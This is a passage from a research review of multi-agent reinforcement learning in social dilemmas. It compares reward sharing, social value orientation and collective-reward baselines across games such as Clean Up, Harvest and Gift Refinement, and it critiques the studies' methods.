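| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
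| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

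Individual reward gave the lowest return in every game. In Coins, returns rose steeply up to a ratio of 0.5 and then stayed level, as expected from the arithmetic. Collective reward was the best setting or within 5% of it in seven of the nine games. In the other two, it earned less than the best ratio, by 13% in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena and 46% in Clean Up.

In Clean Up, agents earned nothing on individual reward, 970 on collective reward and 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions led to reward. The weights make this plausible. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 gives an agent 0.25 for an apple it picks and 0.125 for an apple anyone else picks, while collective reward, averaged over the group, gives it about 0.143 for every apple. The signal for picking an apple is therefore 75% stronger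 at a ratio of 0.5, but the incentive to clean is only slightly weaker. If cleaning lets each of the other six agents pick one more apple, the cleaner receives 0.75 instead of 0.86. If all agents' rewards vary independently and equally, an agent's own reward accounts for 40% of the variance in its training signal at a ratio of 0.5, compared with 14% under collective reward.

The sweep does not test this explanation separately, and its last step may change the scale of the reward as well as the ratio. At a ratio of 1, the exchange formula gives each agent the group's average reward, but Guo and colleagues say the common reward is typically the total, which in Clean Up would be seven times as large. Returns already appeared to fall between ratios of 0.5 and 0.75, which a difference in scale could not explain, but the standard deviations there are so large that the fall is uncertain. Whatever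 the cause, IPPO trained on collective reward earned little more than half of what the same algorithm can earn in this game.

Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement needed the most sharing. In Harvest: Open, one agent can destroy a patch for everyone by taking its last apple, and only full collective reward came within 5% of the best return. The Closed and Partnership versions divide the apples between rooms, which limits the damage, and a ratio of 0.75 was enough.

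In Gift Refinement, agents collect tokens and can consume each for a reward of 1 or give it to another agent, which turns it into three. A token can triple twice this way. Guo and colleagues attribute the steep losses at lower ratios to a strong incentive to free-ride. But a gift that the recipient consumes earns the giver 3 times the ratio, so giving is more rewarding than consuming at any ratio above one third. At 0.5, the agents had a reason to give, yet they earned only 299 of a possible 505. Above one third, the losses are more likely to come from difficulty learning to give, since the giver gets nothing until another agent consumes the tokens.

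Older studies have tried both mixing rewards and changing only some agents' rewards. The master's thesis *Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhabinets, 2022) reviews an example of each. The first study blended agents' personal preferences with a group goal in two cooperative environments. In every case, at least one blend outperformed the group goal alone. The second changed the reward of a single agent in games like the Stag Hunt. Giving one agent a prosocial reward made the whole group much more likely to settle on the better equilibrium.

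### Rewarding a target angle

Social value orientation changes the reward in a different way. In the version Guo and colleagues used, an agent trains on

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ − arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)|

where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, θ is a target angle and w sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that earns exactly as much as the others is at 45 degrees. At a target of 90 degrees, the penalty shrinks as the others earn more relative to the agent.

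In Clean Up, the collective return was 0.02 at 0 degrees, 0.06 at 22.5, 51 at 45, 1,060 at 67.5 and 1,411 at 90. In Gift Refinement, it rose only from 104 at 0 degrees to 107 at 67.5, then reached 228 at 90. All nine games had their highest return at 90 degrees, but Guo and colleagues had tuned w at that angle, which may have favoured it.

At the lower end of this sweep, a target of 0 degrees, an agent's penalty grows whenever the others earn more, so it has a reason to keep their rewards down. This differs from plain individual reward, and in some games the gap in returns is large. The return in Mushrooms was 6 at 0 degrees but 232 on individual reward, and in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena it was 23 against 144. Comparing 0 with 90 degrees therefore overstates what agents gain when they stop being only self-interested.

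The upper end of the range, 90 degrees, also differs from collective reward, because the agent still receives its own reward in full and can reduce its penalty by earning less than the others. Guo and colleagues observed that altruistic agents in the Harvest games sometimes left apples for others to pick, which lowered the total return. In Harvest: Open, an average of 38 apples remained on the map at 90 degrees and the return was 255, compared with 24 apples and a return of 420 under collective reward.

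Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested the same kind of reward with much less training. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, they trained groups of five PPO agents for up to a million steps. Some agents received a social value orientation, which required access to the others' rewards. Others were "self-supervised", meaning they added a bonus computed from their own observations, such as a curiosity bonus for situations they failed to predict. In Clean Up, the groups with a social value orientation did better than the self-supervised ones, and IPPO on individual reward did worst. The best group had varied targets averaging 75 degrees and divided the work, with three agents mainly cleaning and two mainly eating. The curiosity-driven group divided the work the same way but did it less well.

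The gap nearly disappeared in Harvest. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to Harvest being a "pure-motive" environment, in which every agent has an incentive to harvest sustainably. That is hard to reconcile with their own description of the game as a tragedy of the commons, or with the sixfold difference between individual and collective reward in the later Harvest: Open runs. Short training is a more likely explanation. Guo and colleagues list 300 million steps for Clean Up, 300 times as many as Xiang and colleagues used.

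### MAPPO and VDN beside IPPO on collective reward

Comparing a team algorithm with IPPO shows what the team algorithm contributes if both train on collective reward. Guo and colleagues specify a shared reward in their settings for MAPPO in Clean Up. They give no such setting for VDN, which can only learn from a single reward.

They plot the returns of both algorithms as curves and describe the main differences in words. MAPPO did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but fell behind IPPO on collective reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement, and its training was less stable. VDN earned more than IPPO on individual reward in Coins, the three Harvest games, Mushrooms and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, but they do not list Clean Up, Coop Mining or Gift Refinement among its successes. They also counted one behaviour per game as a sign of cooperation:

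| Game and behaviour counted | IPPO, individual | IPPO, collective | MAPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: coins of own colour taken | 101 | 164 | 126 | 15 |
| Harvest: Open: apples left | 0.9 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| Harvest: Closed: apples left | 1.7 | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Harvest: Partnership: apples left | 1.4 | 18 | 16 | 27 |
| Clean Up: river tiles cleaned | 9 | 110 | 134 | 14 |
| Coop Mining: gold mined | 298 | 522 | 571 | 285 |
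| Mushrooms: blue mushrooms eaten | 4 | 20 | 23 | 10 |
| Gift Refinement: tokens received | 0.03 | 28 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena: "cooperate" tokens | 59 | 74 | 120 | 78 |

With collective reward, MAPPO's counts are higher than IPPO's in five games and lower in four. In Clean Up, IPPO's cleaning rose from 9 tiles to 110 when only the reward changed, and MAPPO cleaned 24 more than that, so most of the increase came from the reward. The additional 24 tiles may not be due to MAPPO's central value function, because the two algorithms also used different learning rates and batch settings.

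VDN agents cleaned barely more than selfish IPPO agents, and in Gift Refinement they gave each other almost nothing. If VDN was trained on a team reward, its agents had no incentive to free-ride, so these are failures of learning. Guo and colleagues blame the way VDN adds up a separate value for each agent, which cannot capture how agents' actions interact. But VDN also learns action values from past experience, while IPPO adjusts policies directly, and that difference could matter as much.

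The figures for Coins are inconsistent. Each coin an agent collects adds 1 to the group's total if it matches the agent's colour and subtracts 1 otherwise, so VDN's 15 matching coins allow a return of at most 15. IPPO on individual reward earned 39, yet Guo and colleagues report that VDN did better. The coin count and the return curve may come from different runs or use different units.

### Hidden gifts

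Agents can fail to cooperate even when no one gains by defecting. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a task called Manitokan, in which two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 when both doors are open. To earn that bonus, the first agent must drop the key after using it so the other can pick it up. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there. The task is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find.

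Malenfant and Richards call the task fully cooperative because an agent loses nothing by leaving the key. Strictly, the agents' rewards differ, since opening a door rewards only the agent who opened it. But the key is useless to an agent that has already opened its own door, so the agent has no temptation to keep it and there is no social dilemma.

None of the first nine algorithms tested, including VDN, QMIX, COMA, MAPPO and IPPO, opened both doors as often as agents that acted at random. MAPPO and IPPO agents learned to open their own doors, but VDN, QMIX and COMA agents lost that ability. VDN and QMIX agents eventually stopped dropping the key, either because they held on to it or because they avoided it.

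This result does not isolate the effect of value decomposition. Malenfant and Richards also gave a single agent a simpler task, fetching a key and opening one door. A standard Q-learning agent never exceeded 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings, and did worse than the policy-gradient agents. VDN and QMIX build on Q-learning, so Q-learning itself may explain some of their poor performance.

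Plain policy-gradient agents, which learn without PPO's limit on the size of each update, began to succeed once each agent received its own last action as an input. The agent could then remember that it had dropped the key when the bonus arrived. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed with the same input.

Malenfant and Richards changed only the reward for these successful agents. Agents that received only the door rewards never opened both doors, because whichever agent reached the key first kept it. Agents that received only the bonus succeeded far less often than agents that received both. An agent must learn to carry the key to its door before dropping the key can be useful, and the door reward teaches it to do so. Without the door reward, the two agents receive only a single reward at the end of a long sequence of actions.

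Collective reward differs from "just the bonus" because the sum of both agents' rewards would still include 0.5 for each door. Malenfant and Richards did not test the policy-gradient agents on collective reward. Their experiment therefore shows that small rewards along the way help a group reach a joint goal, but not that those rewards have to be private.

They also tried adding rewards for the behaviour they wanted. A one-off reward for dropping the key after opening the door made agents learn faster. A penalty for every step an agent held the key after opening its door was meant to have the same effect, but it led agents to avoid the key altogether.

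### How much sharing a game requires

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the self-interest level, s\*, which is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, s\* is two thirds. An earlier paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), defined s\* for games in which players choose once. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number, adding a constant to them, or repeating the game a fixed number of times does not change s\*.

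In a public goods game, how much of their own reward players can keep and still want to contribute depends on the size of the group. Each of n players can put a dollar into a pot, which is multiplied by k and divided equally, so a contributed dollar gives everyone k/n. After reward exchange, with each player keeping a share s of their own reward, contributing changes the contributor's reward by k/n − s, so it pays only if s is below k/n. If the pot triples, each of seven players can keep up to about 43% of their reward and still want to contribute, but each of 30 players can keep only 10%.

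Games such as Clean Up are too complex for this calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training PPO agents. They began with one agent and added others until the game was full, training them all on individual reward. Then they lowered s step by step and kept training, so that the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. They repeated this five times for each game. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group earned about as much as it did at its best setting, according to a statistical test.

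Commons Harvest had a clear threshold. Groups of two to four agents on individual reward managed the apples well, but with five or more they stripped the patches bare. Seven agents recovered when they shared enough:

| Share of own reward kept | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collective return | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Standard deviation | 231 | 171 | 45 | 48 | 30 |

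Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Clean Up. The Clean Up estimate depends on their significance cut-off of 0.1. Agents that kept 0.29 of their own reward earned 4,173 on average, against 4,613 for those that kept 0.25, a difference with a p-value of 0.06. At the more common cut-off of 0.05, this difference would not be significant, and Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest.

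A share of 0.25 among seven agents is a ratio of 0.5, which was also the best setting for Clean Up in Guo and colleagues' sweep. The two papers agree less on Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues found a ratio of 0.4 sufficient, but in Guo and colleagues' sweep, agents in Harvest: Open at a ratio of 0.5 earned only two thirds of what they earned when trained on collective reward. The papers used different maps and training procedures, so the measured level applies to a specific combination of game and training procedure.

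Even with collective reward, seven agents in Commons Harvest together earned less than one agent playing alone. Each of the seven would have received more training reward if one had used the lone agent's policy while the other six stood idle in an empty corner, but they failed to find this simple plan even though their incentives were fully aligned. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had previously played only alone, those at the self-interest level again did better than those on collective reward, in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

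A low return on individual reward can also result from a failure to learn. Willis and colleagues use a stricter definition of a social dilemma, in which the group's total must rise whenever one more agent cooperates. Commons Harvest and Clean Up meet it, but their third game, Externality Mushrooms, does not, because its total is highest when one of the five agents defects. In this game, agents that started in a full group of five each earned less than 40 on individual reward. Any one of them would have earned more by switching to the cooperative policy, so selfishness does not explain their low returns. The benefit of eating the prosocial mushrooms comes much later, and PPO failed to learn the connection. Agents that had started in smaller groups did learn it, and sharing rewards then brought no further gain.

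The return of 0 in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up may have a similar cause, since agents that start from scratch on individual reward may never discover what cleaning does. When Willis and colleagues first taught their agents to clean in an easier, single-player version, even the selfish agents kept cleaning afterwards, though they let the river get dirtier before they started. If so, some of the gain from sharing rewards in Clean Up could come from making cleaning easier to discover. But agents that know about cleaning can still give it up. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested agents run by language models in a version of Clean Up where each saw only its own apple rewards, and reports that they cleaned actively at first but increasingly left the work to others over successive trials.

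The agents that did well at or below the self-interest level were no longer in a social dilemma. Their returns measure how PPO responds to a different reward in a particular game, so they cannot show that PPO enables self-interested agents to cooperate. Willis and colleagues describe reward exchange as a contract between agents, but in the experiments it bound every agent from the start, and none could refuse.

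The original incentives also remain in the game itself. Willis and colleagues took agents trained at the self-interest level in Commons Harvest, mixed them with agents trained on individual reward, and scored each agent by the apples it picked. An agent earned more with the selfish policy no matter how many of the others cooperated.

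## Papers that compare a new method with agents trained on collective reward

Papers that introduce a new method usually change both the algorithm and the reward, and their baselines often include a group of agents trained on collective reward. Researchers use this baseline in three ways. It gives an estimate of the most that any group could earn in the game. It is also an alternative way of getting agents to cooperate, which the new method should beat. If the new method gives agents information about what the others earn, the baseline also serves as a control for how much they gain from that information alone.

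These purposes can conflict. If a new method earns more than the collective-reward agents, it has outperformed a competing method, but the result also means that the agents' reward was too low to serve as an upper bound.

### Calculated and trained ceilings

Yang and colleagues tested their learned incentives in Escape Room, a game simple enough to calculate the maximum total reward by hand. One agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Two agents, one of which must pull the lever, can therefore earn at most 10 − 1 = 9 together. Three agents, two of which must pull it, can earn at most 10 − 2 = 8. Agents with learned incentives came close to both totals.

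The highest possible return in Clean Up is not simple to work out, so Yang and colleagues trained a central actor-critic on the joint reward of two agents and used its return as the ceiling. Agents with learned incentives approached this ceiling on a 7 by 7 map and a harder 10 by 10 map. One agent cleaned, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Plain actor-critic agents trained on individual reward also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples and earned less.

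A trained ceiling is weaker evidence than a calculated one. A trained group's return is a lower bound on the optimum, and it is also an upper bound only if training found the best policies. Training can fall far short of that. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, seven agents on an effective team reward earned less than one agent alone. Yang and colleagues searched for good learning rates and exploration settings, and they list the values they chose in Clean Up for learned incentives and four baselines, but not for the central controller. If they tuned the controller less carefully, learned incentives may be further from the true optimum than the plots suggest.

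The result may also depend on having only two agents. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested learned incentives in Clean Up with three, five and ten agents. Groups of three learned to cooperate within two million steps, but larger groups did less well. The paper attributes such failures to a second-order social dilemma. Rewarding a cleaner lowers the giver's own reward but benefits every picker, so each picker gains by leaving the others to do it. With one cleaner and one picker, this problem cannot arise because there is no other picker to reward the cleaner.

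The 2021 paper's remedy is to push agents that behave alike towards giving similar rewards. Its baselines were selfish actor-critic agents and three other methods for social dilemmas, with no group trained on collective reward. The experiments can therefore rank these methods, but they don't show how much more a group could have earned.

### A ceiling below the method

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASE, a method in which agents give away part of their rewards. An agent decides how much to give a partner by comparing its expected return after the partner's actual action with the average across all the actions the partner could have taken. This is COMA's counterfactual comparison, except that it measures what a partner's action is worth to the agent itself. The gifts come out of the giver's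 reward, whereas Yang and colleagues' agents add new reward to the system.

Kong and colleagues also trained "group optimal" agents to maximize the collective reward, and presented the agents' return as an approximate upper bound. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents reached the best possible total, 2 per round. Each cooperator adds 1 to the pair's total whatever the other player does, so two LASE agents that each cooperated about 93% of the time earned roughly 1.86 per round.

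The group-optimal agents also earned more than LASE in Coins, Clean Up and Sequential Snowdrift. In Sequential Snowdrift, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 and each of the four agents gains 6, so each pile adds 24 − 4 = 20 to the total. The maximum for all six piles is therefore 120, which LASE nearly reached. Kong and colleagues attribute the group-optimal agents' higher returns to the agents' objective and to the strong assumption that every agent has access to everyone's rewards.

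In Sequential Stag Hunt, however, the group-optimal agents earned less than LASE. An agent can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or two or more agents can catch a stag together and split a reward of 10. An agent leaves the game as soon as it has caught something. Four agents do best by catching two stags in pairs, for a total of 20, and LASE nearly achieved that too. Kong and colleagues explain the failure of the group-optimal agents by the rule that hunters leave the game. Suppose agents A and B catch the first stag, and C and D catch the second:

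1. When A and B catch their stag, the group earns 10, and all four agents receive this as training reward.
2. A and B leave the game, and their training reward stops.
3. When C and D catch their stag, the group earns another 10, but only C and D receive it.
4. A and B have now received 10 each, while C and D have received 20 each, so agents learn that it pays to let others hunt first.
5. If all four agents wait until the last few steps, they have little time left to meet at a stag, and they are likely to miss it.

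With individual reward, each of the four agents would have received 5, whether it hunted first or last. LASE agents were close to individual reward in this game because they gave away only about 7% of their rewards, compared with 35% in Clean Up.

Kong and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. But better credit assignment would not solve it, because an agent does receive more training reward by waiting for others to hunt. This is because agents stop receiving the group's reward when they leave, so the game they trained on was not fully cooperative. If absent agents kept receiving the group's reward until the end of the episode, they would have no reason to wait. Kong and colleagues did not try this, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

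Kong and colleagues also placed one group-optimal agent among three self-interested agents in Clean Up and trained all four together. The group's total reward rose to about the same level as with one LASE agent, but the group-optimal agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. The LASE agent used gifts to get one of its partners to clean. This experiment treats the collective-reward agent as a competing method, and they conclude that LASE is safer because it can avoid exploitation.

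### A rival with a limited number of steps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, treat collective reward as a rival throughout. Their method, altruistic gradient adjustment or AgA, starts from the direction that improves the collective reward and adjusts it using each agent's individual reward. They first tested it in a public goods game with two players. Each player has a budget of 1 and contributes an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1. The contributions grow by half and the players split the result equally, so player i receives

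pᵢ = 1 − aᵢ + 0.75(a₁ + a₂)

and the two payoffs add up to

p₁ + p₂ = 2 + 0.5(a₁ + a₂)

The total rises by 0.5 for every unit that either player contributes, whatever the other does. It is highest, at 3, when both contribute everything, and there is no lower peak where a learner could get stuck. The total also equals 2 plus the average contribution, so the reported totals reveal how much the agents contributed:

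| Agents trained on | Total payoff | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| Collective payoff | 2.81 | 0.81 |
| Both, combined by AgA | 2.90 | 0.90 |
| Best possible | 3 | 1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that AgA approaches the social optimum more effectively than the alternatives. But they stopped every run after at most 100 steps, when even the self-interested agents were still learning. Those agents should end up contributing nothing, because a player loses 0.25 for every unit it contributes, but they were still contributing 0.32. If the average contribution started at 0.5, the self-interested agents had moved 37% of the way to zero. Agents trained on the collective payoff had moved 63% of the way to their endpoint, and AgA agents 81%. The gap between AgA and the collective baseline may therefore reflect a difference in learning speed.

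Whether it is depends on how the learned parameters determine the contributions, which Li and colleagues do not specify. AgA moves the parameters against the direction

g_c + λ(g + Hg_c)

where g_c is the gradient of the collective loss (the negative of the collective payoff), g contains each agent's gradient of its own loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. A rule sets the sign of λ at every step. Li and colleagues prove that, near points where g_c is zero, this rule turns the update towards stable points and away from unstable ones.

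If the parameters were the contributions themselves, H would be zero because the total payoff is linear. The rule would then set λ to zero, and AgA would make the same updates as the collective baseline. The results differ, so the contributions must depend nonlinearly on the parameters.

A common choice is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With that function, the rule makes λ negative almost everywhere in this game. AgA then subtracts the individual gradients, which favour contributing less, so it pushes harder towards contributing. Li and colleagues give λ a size of 1 for this game. At that value, AgA's steps are about one and a half times as long as the collective baseline's and point in nearly the same direction, so raising the baseline's learning rate by half would have almost the same effect.

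The reported step counts also suggest a difference in speed. Over all runs, the collective baseline took 3,252 steps and AgA took 1,389. That difference is larger than expected from the logistic function, so other details of the setup probably matter. Each AgA step took longer to compute, and the baseline finished slightly sooner overall, in 910 milliseconds against 1,035. Many of the baseline's runs must have ended before the limit of 100 steps, so they may have stopped where the updates had become very small. If so, more steps might not close the gap completely.

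### AgA in Clean Up and StarCraft

In Clean Up with five agents, AgA earned 105.15, about 56% more than the next best method, which adds a multiple of the group's total to each agent's own reward. Agents trained on plain collective reward did worse than both. Li and colleagues tried four values of λ and used the best, 100, in the comparison.

AgA and the collective baseline did not share the same collective objective. For AgA, Li and colleagues defined it as the sum over all agents of

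rᵢ − α(1 − arctan(Σ rⱼ / rᵢ))

where the inner sum runs over the other agents and α is a constant. They describe this as a way to improve both the group's performance and the distribution of rewards. With five agents, the arctangents add up to 6.63 if everyone earns the same and 6.28 if one agent earns everything, so the extra term favours equal shares. Their social value orientation baseline uses the same expression, but each of its agents maximizes only its own version. AgA's lead over plain collective reward could therefore come from the gradient adjustment, the fairness term or a combination of the two.

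Two of their other experiments help separate these explanations. They trained an older gradient-adjustment method on the same fairness-adjusted objective, and it earned no more than the runner-up, so the fairness term does not guarantee a high return. They also ran AgA without the rule that sets the sign of λ. That version improved less in the second half of training, which suggests the adjustment itself matters. A direct test would be to train ordinary PPO agents on the fairness-adjusted objective.

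Li and colleagues also built a larger game, Selfish-MMM2, from a battle in the video game StarCraft II. In the original task, ten agents share one reward for fighting a stronger computer-controlled team. In Selfish-MMM2, each agent is rewarded only for the damage it does itself and is penalized if it dies. This creates a conflict of interest, most clearly for the one Medivac, a unit that heals others and has no weapon. It gets no reward for healing, so it can learn only to stay alive from its own reward.

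AgA won 92.64% of its battles, which Li and colleagues report as 23.61% above the next best method. The experiment is weaker evidence about the difference between individual and collective reward, because the individual baseline used IPPO with a separate network for each agent, while the collective baseline used MAPPO with one shared network. Comparing those two baselines changes the reward, the critic's information and the number of networks at once. The comparison between AgA and the collective baseline has fewer confounds because both used MAPPO.

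The score in Selfish-MMM2 is the share of battles won, but the agents' rewards, and therefore their sum, depend only on damage and deaths. A group trained on the sum might do a lot of damage and still lose, so even perfect training on collective reward might not give the highest possible win rate.

### A control for access to others' rewards

Some new methods give each agent information about what the others earn. Kim and Sycara's agents, for example, use a critic with separate outputs for individual and collective value. If such a method beats self-interested agents, the information alone might explain the difference. Training the same algorithm on the average reward shows how much of the gain comes from adding everyone's rewards to the training signal.

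Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, ran this control for pairs of agents. All their agents used the same actor-critic algorithm. One pair learned from individual rewards, another from the average of both agents' rewards, and a third from a formula that combines the two agents' returns:

u = (αRₛᵖ + (1 − α)Rₒᵖ)^(1/p)

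Here Rₛ is the agent's own future return, Rₒ is the other agent's, and α is the weight the agent puts on its own return. The exponent p sets how strongly the agent favors equal returns. If α is 0.5 and p is 1, the formula gives the plain average, so the control is a special case of the method.

In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 and p to 0.2. If both agents earn 10, each then has a utility of 10. If one earns 20 and the other nothing, the total is the same, but the utility of the agent with 20 falls to about 0.05 and that of the other to 3.4. In Harvest, they used a milder setting of p = 0.6. The table shows the total reward per step:

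| Trained on | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Combined formula | 0.31 | 0.72 |

In Clean Up, the formula raised the total by 0.19 over individual reward, and plain averaging accounts for 0.06 of that. In Harvest, plain averaging accounts for 0.09 of a gain of 0.23. Roughly two thirds of the improvement in Clean Up and three fifths in Harvest therefore came from how the formula combines rewards. However, Wei and colleagues tuned α and p, while the plain average has no parameters to tune.

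The agents trained on the average reward failed to maximize it. Maximizing the average also maximizes the total, so these agents would have earned at least 0.31 in Clean Up if they had learned perfectly. In every run, one of them did all the cleaning and the other ate. With the combined formula, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. The two kinds of pairs cleaned almost the same amount, but the averaging pairs earned 38% less reward for the same amount of cleaning. The agents' cleaning beam failed half the time in this version of the game, which may explain why a single cleaner did so poorly.

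This result also weakens the case for treating the score of agents trained on collective reward as a ceiling. Agents trained on a distorted version of that reward earned more collective reward than agents trained on the undistorted version. The fairness preference probably helped because it gave both agents a reason to keep working, and it led them to a pattern of cooperation that agents trained on the ordinary average had not found.

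### Team algorithms as baselines in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use QMIX, VDN and MAPPO in social dilemmas, and explain the choice in different ways. *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, groups its baselines by aim, with independent learners under "egoism" and QMIX, MAPPO, MADDPG and learners trained on average reward under "utilitarianism". The paper's own methods let self-interested agents form voluntary groups, called federations, in which they exchange policy parameters or gradients.

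The "utilitarian" label fits QMIX, which needs a single group reward, but MADDPG and MAPPO can also train each agent on its own reward.

In three games about sharing limited resources, IPPO on individual reward and the federation method earned the highest totals, while IPPO on average reward and MAPPO did worse. Dong, Li and colleagues mention that one of these games, Job Scheduling, has only a single resource, which may explain why average reward didn't help there. If the group earns the same amount no matter which agent uses the resource, selfish agents that keep it busy already maximize the total, so averaging removes no conflict that lowers the group's return and only makes the training signal less informative. In Clean Up and Harvest, which do have such a conflict, they compared their methods with independent Q-learning on average reward and again reported higher totals for the federations.

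Morri and colleagues chose QMIX because it takes both agents' cumulative reward into account. It failed to reach the highest total in any of their three matrix games, while their own method reached it quickly in each. They call this failure interesting because QMIX had access to the cumulative reward by construction. Even with that reward, QMIX can settle on the safer action in a summed Stag Hunt if its agents choose that action often enough in training.

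In CleanUp-Lite, QMIX earned a high total reward but divided it very unequally. Two actor-critic baselines without reward sharing matched its total, and the new method exceeded it. Either these self-interested baselines had already overcome the dilemma in this small game, or QMIX was far from the optimum. QMIX's total does not show which is true, because QMIX is itself a trained baseline.

Guo and colleagues provide a more useful reference for team algorithms, because they also trained IPPO on collective reward.

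### The protocols side by side

The table shows what changed between each collective-reward baseline and the new method. "Own" means the agent's individual reward.

| Study and game | Purpose of the baseline | Baseline's algorithm and reward | New method's algorithm and reward | Information in training | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Clean Up | Ceiling | Central actor-critic, joint reward | Actor-critic, own reward plus incentives | Baseline: central training. Method: others' actions, and their policies or a model of them | Learned incentives come close to the upper bound |
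| Kong and colleagues, four larger games | Ceiling, later rival | Group-optimal agents, collective reward | Actor-critic, own reward after gifts | Baseline: everyone's rewards. Method: others' actions, and gifts | Gifts support cooperation and protect agents from exploitation |
| Li and colleagues, public goods | Rival | Gradient learning, collective payoff | Adjusted gradient, own and collective payoff | Both: everyone's payoffs | AgA comes closest to the optimum |
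| Li and colleagues, Clean Up and Harvest | Rival | PPO, collective reward | PPO with adjusted gradient, own and fairness-adjusted collective reward | Both: everyone's rewards | AgA earns the most |
| Li and colleagues, Selfish-MMM2 | Rival | MAPPO, collective reward | MAPPO with adjusted gradient, own and collective reward | Both: everyone's rewards and a central critic | AgA wins most often |
| Wei and colleagues, Clean Up and Harvest | Control and rival | Actor-critic, average reward | Same actor-critic, formula that favours equality | Both: everyone's rewards | Altruism and fairness together lead to mutual cooperation |
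| Dong, Li and colleagues, resource games | Rival | IPPO, average reward | Independent learners, own reward and federation | Baseline: average reward. Method: shared parameters or gradients | Federations balance total and equality better |
| Morri and colleagues, matrix games and CleanUp-Lite | Rival | QMIX, summed reward | Actor-critic, own reward | Baseline: summed reward. Method: others' actions | Agents can cooperate without sharing rewards |
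| Guo and colleagues, nine games | Rival, and reference for team algorithms | IPPO, collective reward | IPPO, reward exchange | Both: everyone's rewards | Keeping some individual incentive helps in Clean Up |

Wei et al. and Guo et al. kept the algorithm fixed, so their comparisons mainly test the effect of the reward. Morri et al. changed the algorithm as well as the reward, so QMIX's worse performance supports the practical claim that agents in these games can earn as much without access to each other's rewards as QMIX earned with that access. It does not show that the new algorithm learns better than QMIX from the same reward.

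### Whether the summed reward favours the baseline

Researchers often present training a baseline on collective reward as generous to the baseline. Yang and colleagues call it unfair to their own method, Kong and colleagues point to the strong assumption behind it, and Morri and colleagues stress that QMIX failed despite receiving the cumulative reward. The argument is good as far as incentives are concerned, because a method that does as well on individual reward has solved a harder incentive problem.

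Collective reward makes the incentive problem easier, but it can make learning harder because everyone else's rewards add noise. In the resource games of Dong, Li and colleagues, IPPO did worse when trained on average reward than on individual reward. To find out whether summing rewards favours a baseline, researchers therefore have to train the same algorithm on both rewards in each game.

A more basic objection is that summing the rewards replaces the problem the baseline was supposed to solve. Yang and colleagues write that social dilemmas "cannot canonically be reduced to fully cooperative problems". Several rewards can be combined into one in many ways, and different ways can make different policies optimal. A plain sum ignores who earns what, while the formulas of Li and colleagues and Wei and colleagues favour equal shares. Training QMIX on the sum tests it on only one of these possible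 team games, so a low score there doesn't show how it would do on another.

The objection is weaker when the baseline serves as an upper bound on total reward, since the sum is then what researchers want to maximize. It matters more when they present the baseline as a competing method and conclude that cooperative algorithms cannot handle mixed motives. Training on summed rewards removes the mixed motives, so the algorithm's failure must have another cause, such as noise, limited exploration or an unsuitable way of representing values. Pant and Yu vary the reward across all their algorithms partly for this reason, as the ranking may depend on how cooperative the reward is.

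## Measures of who gets the reward

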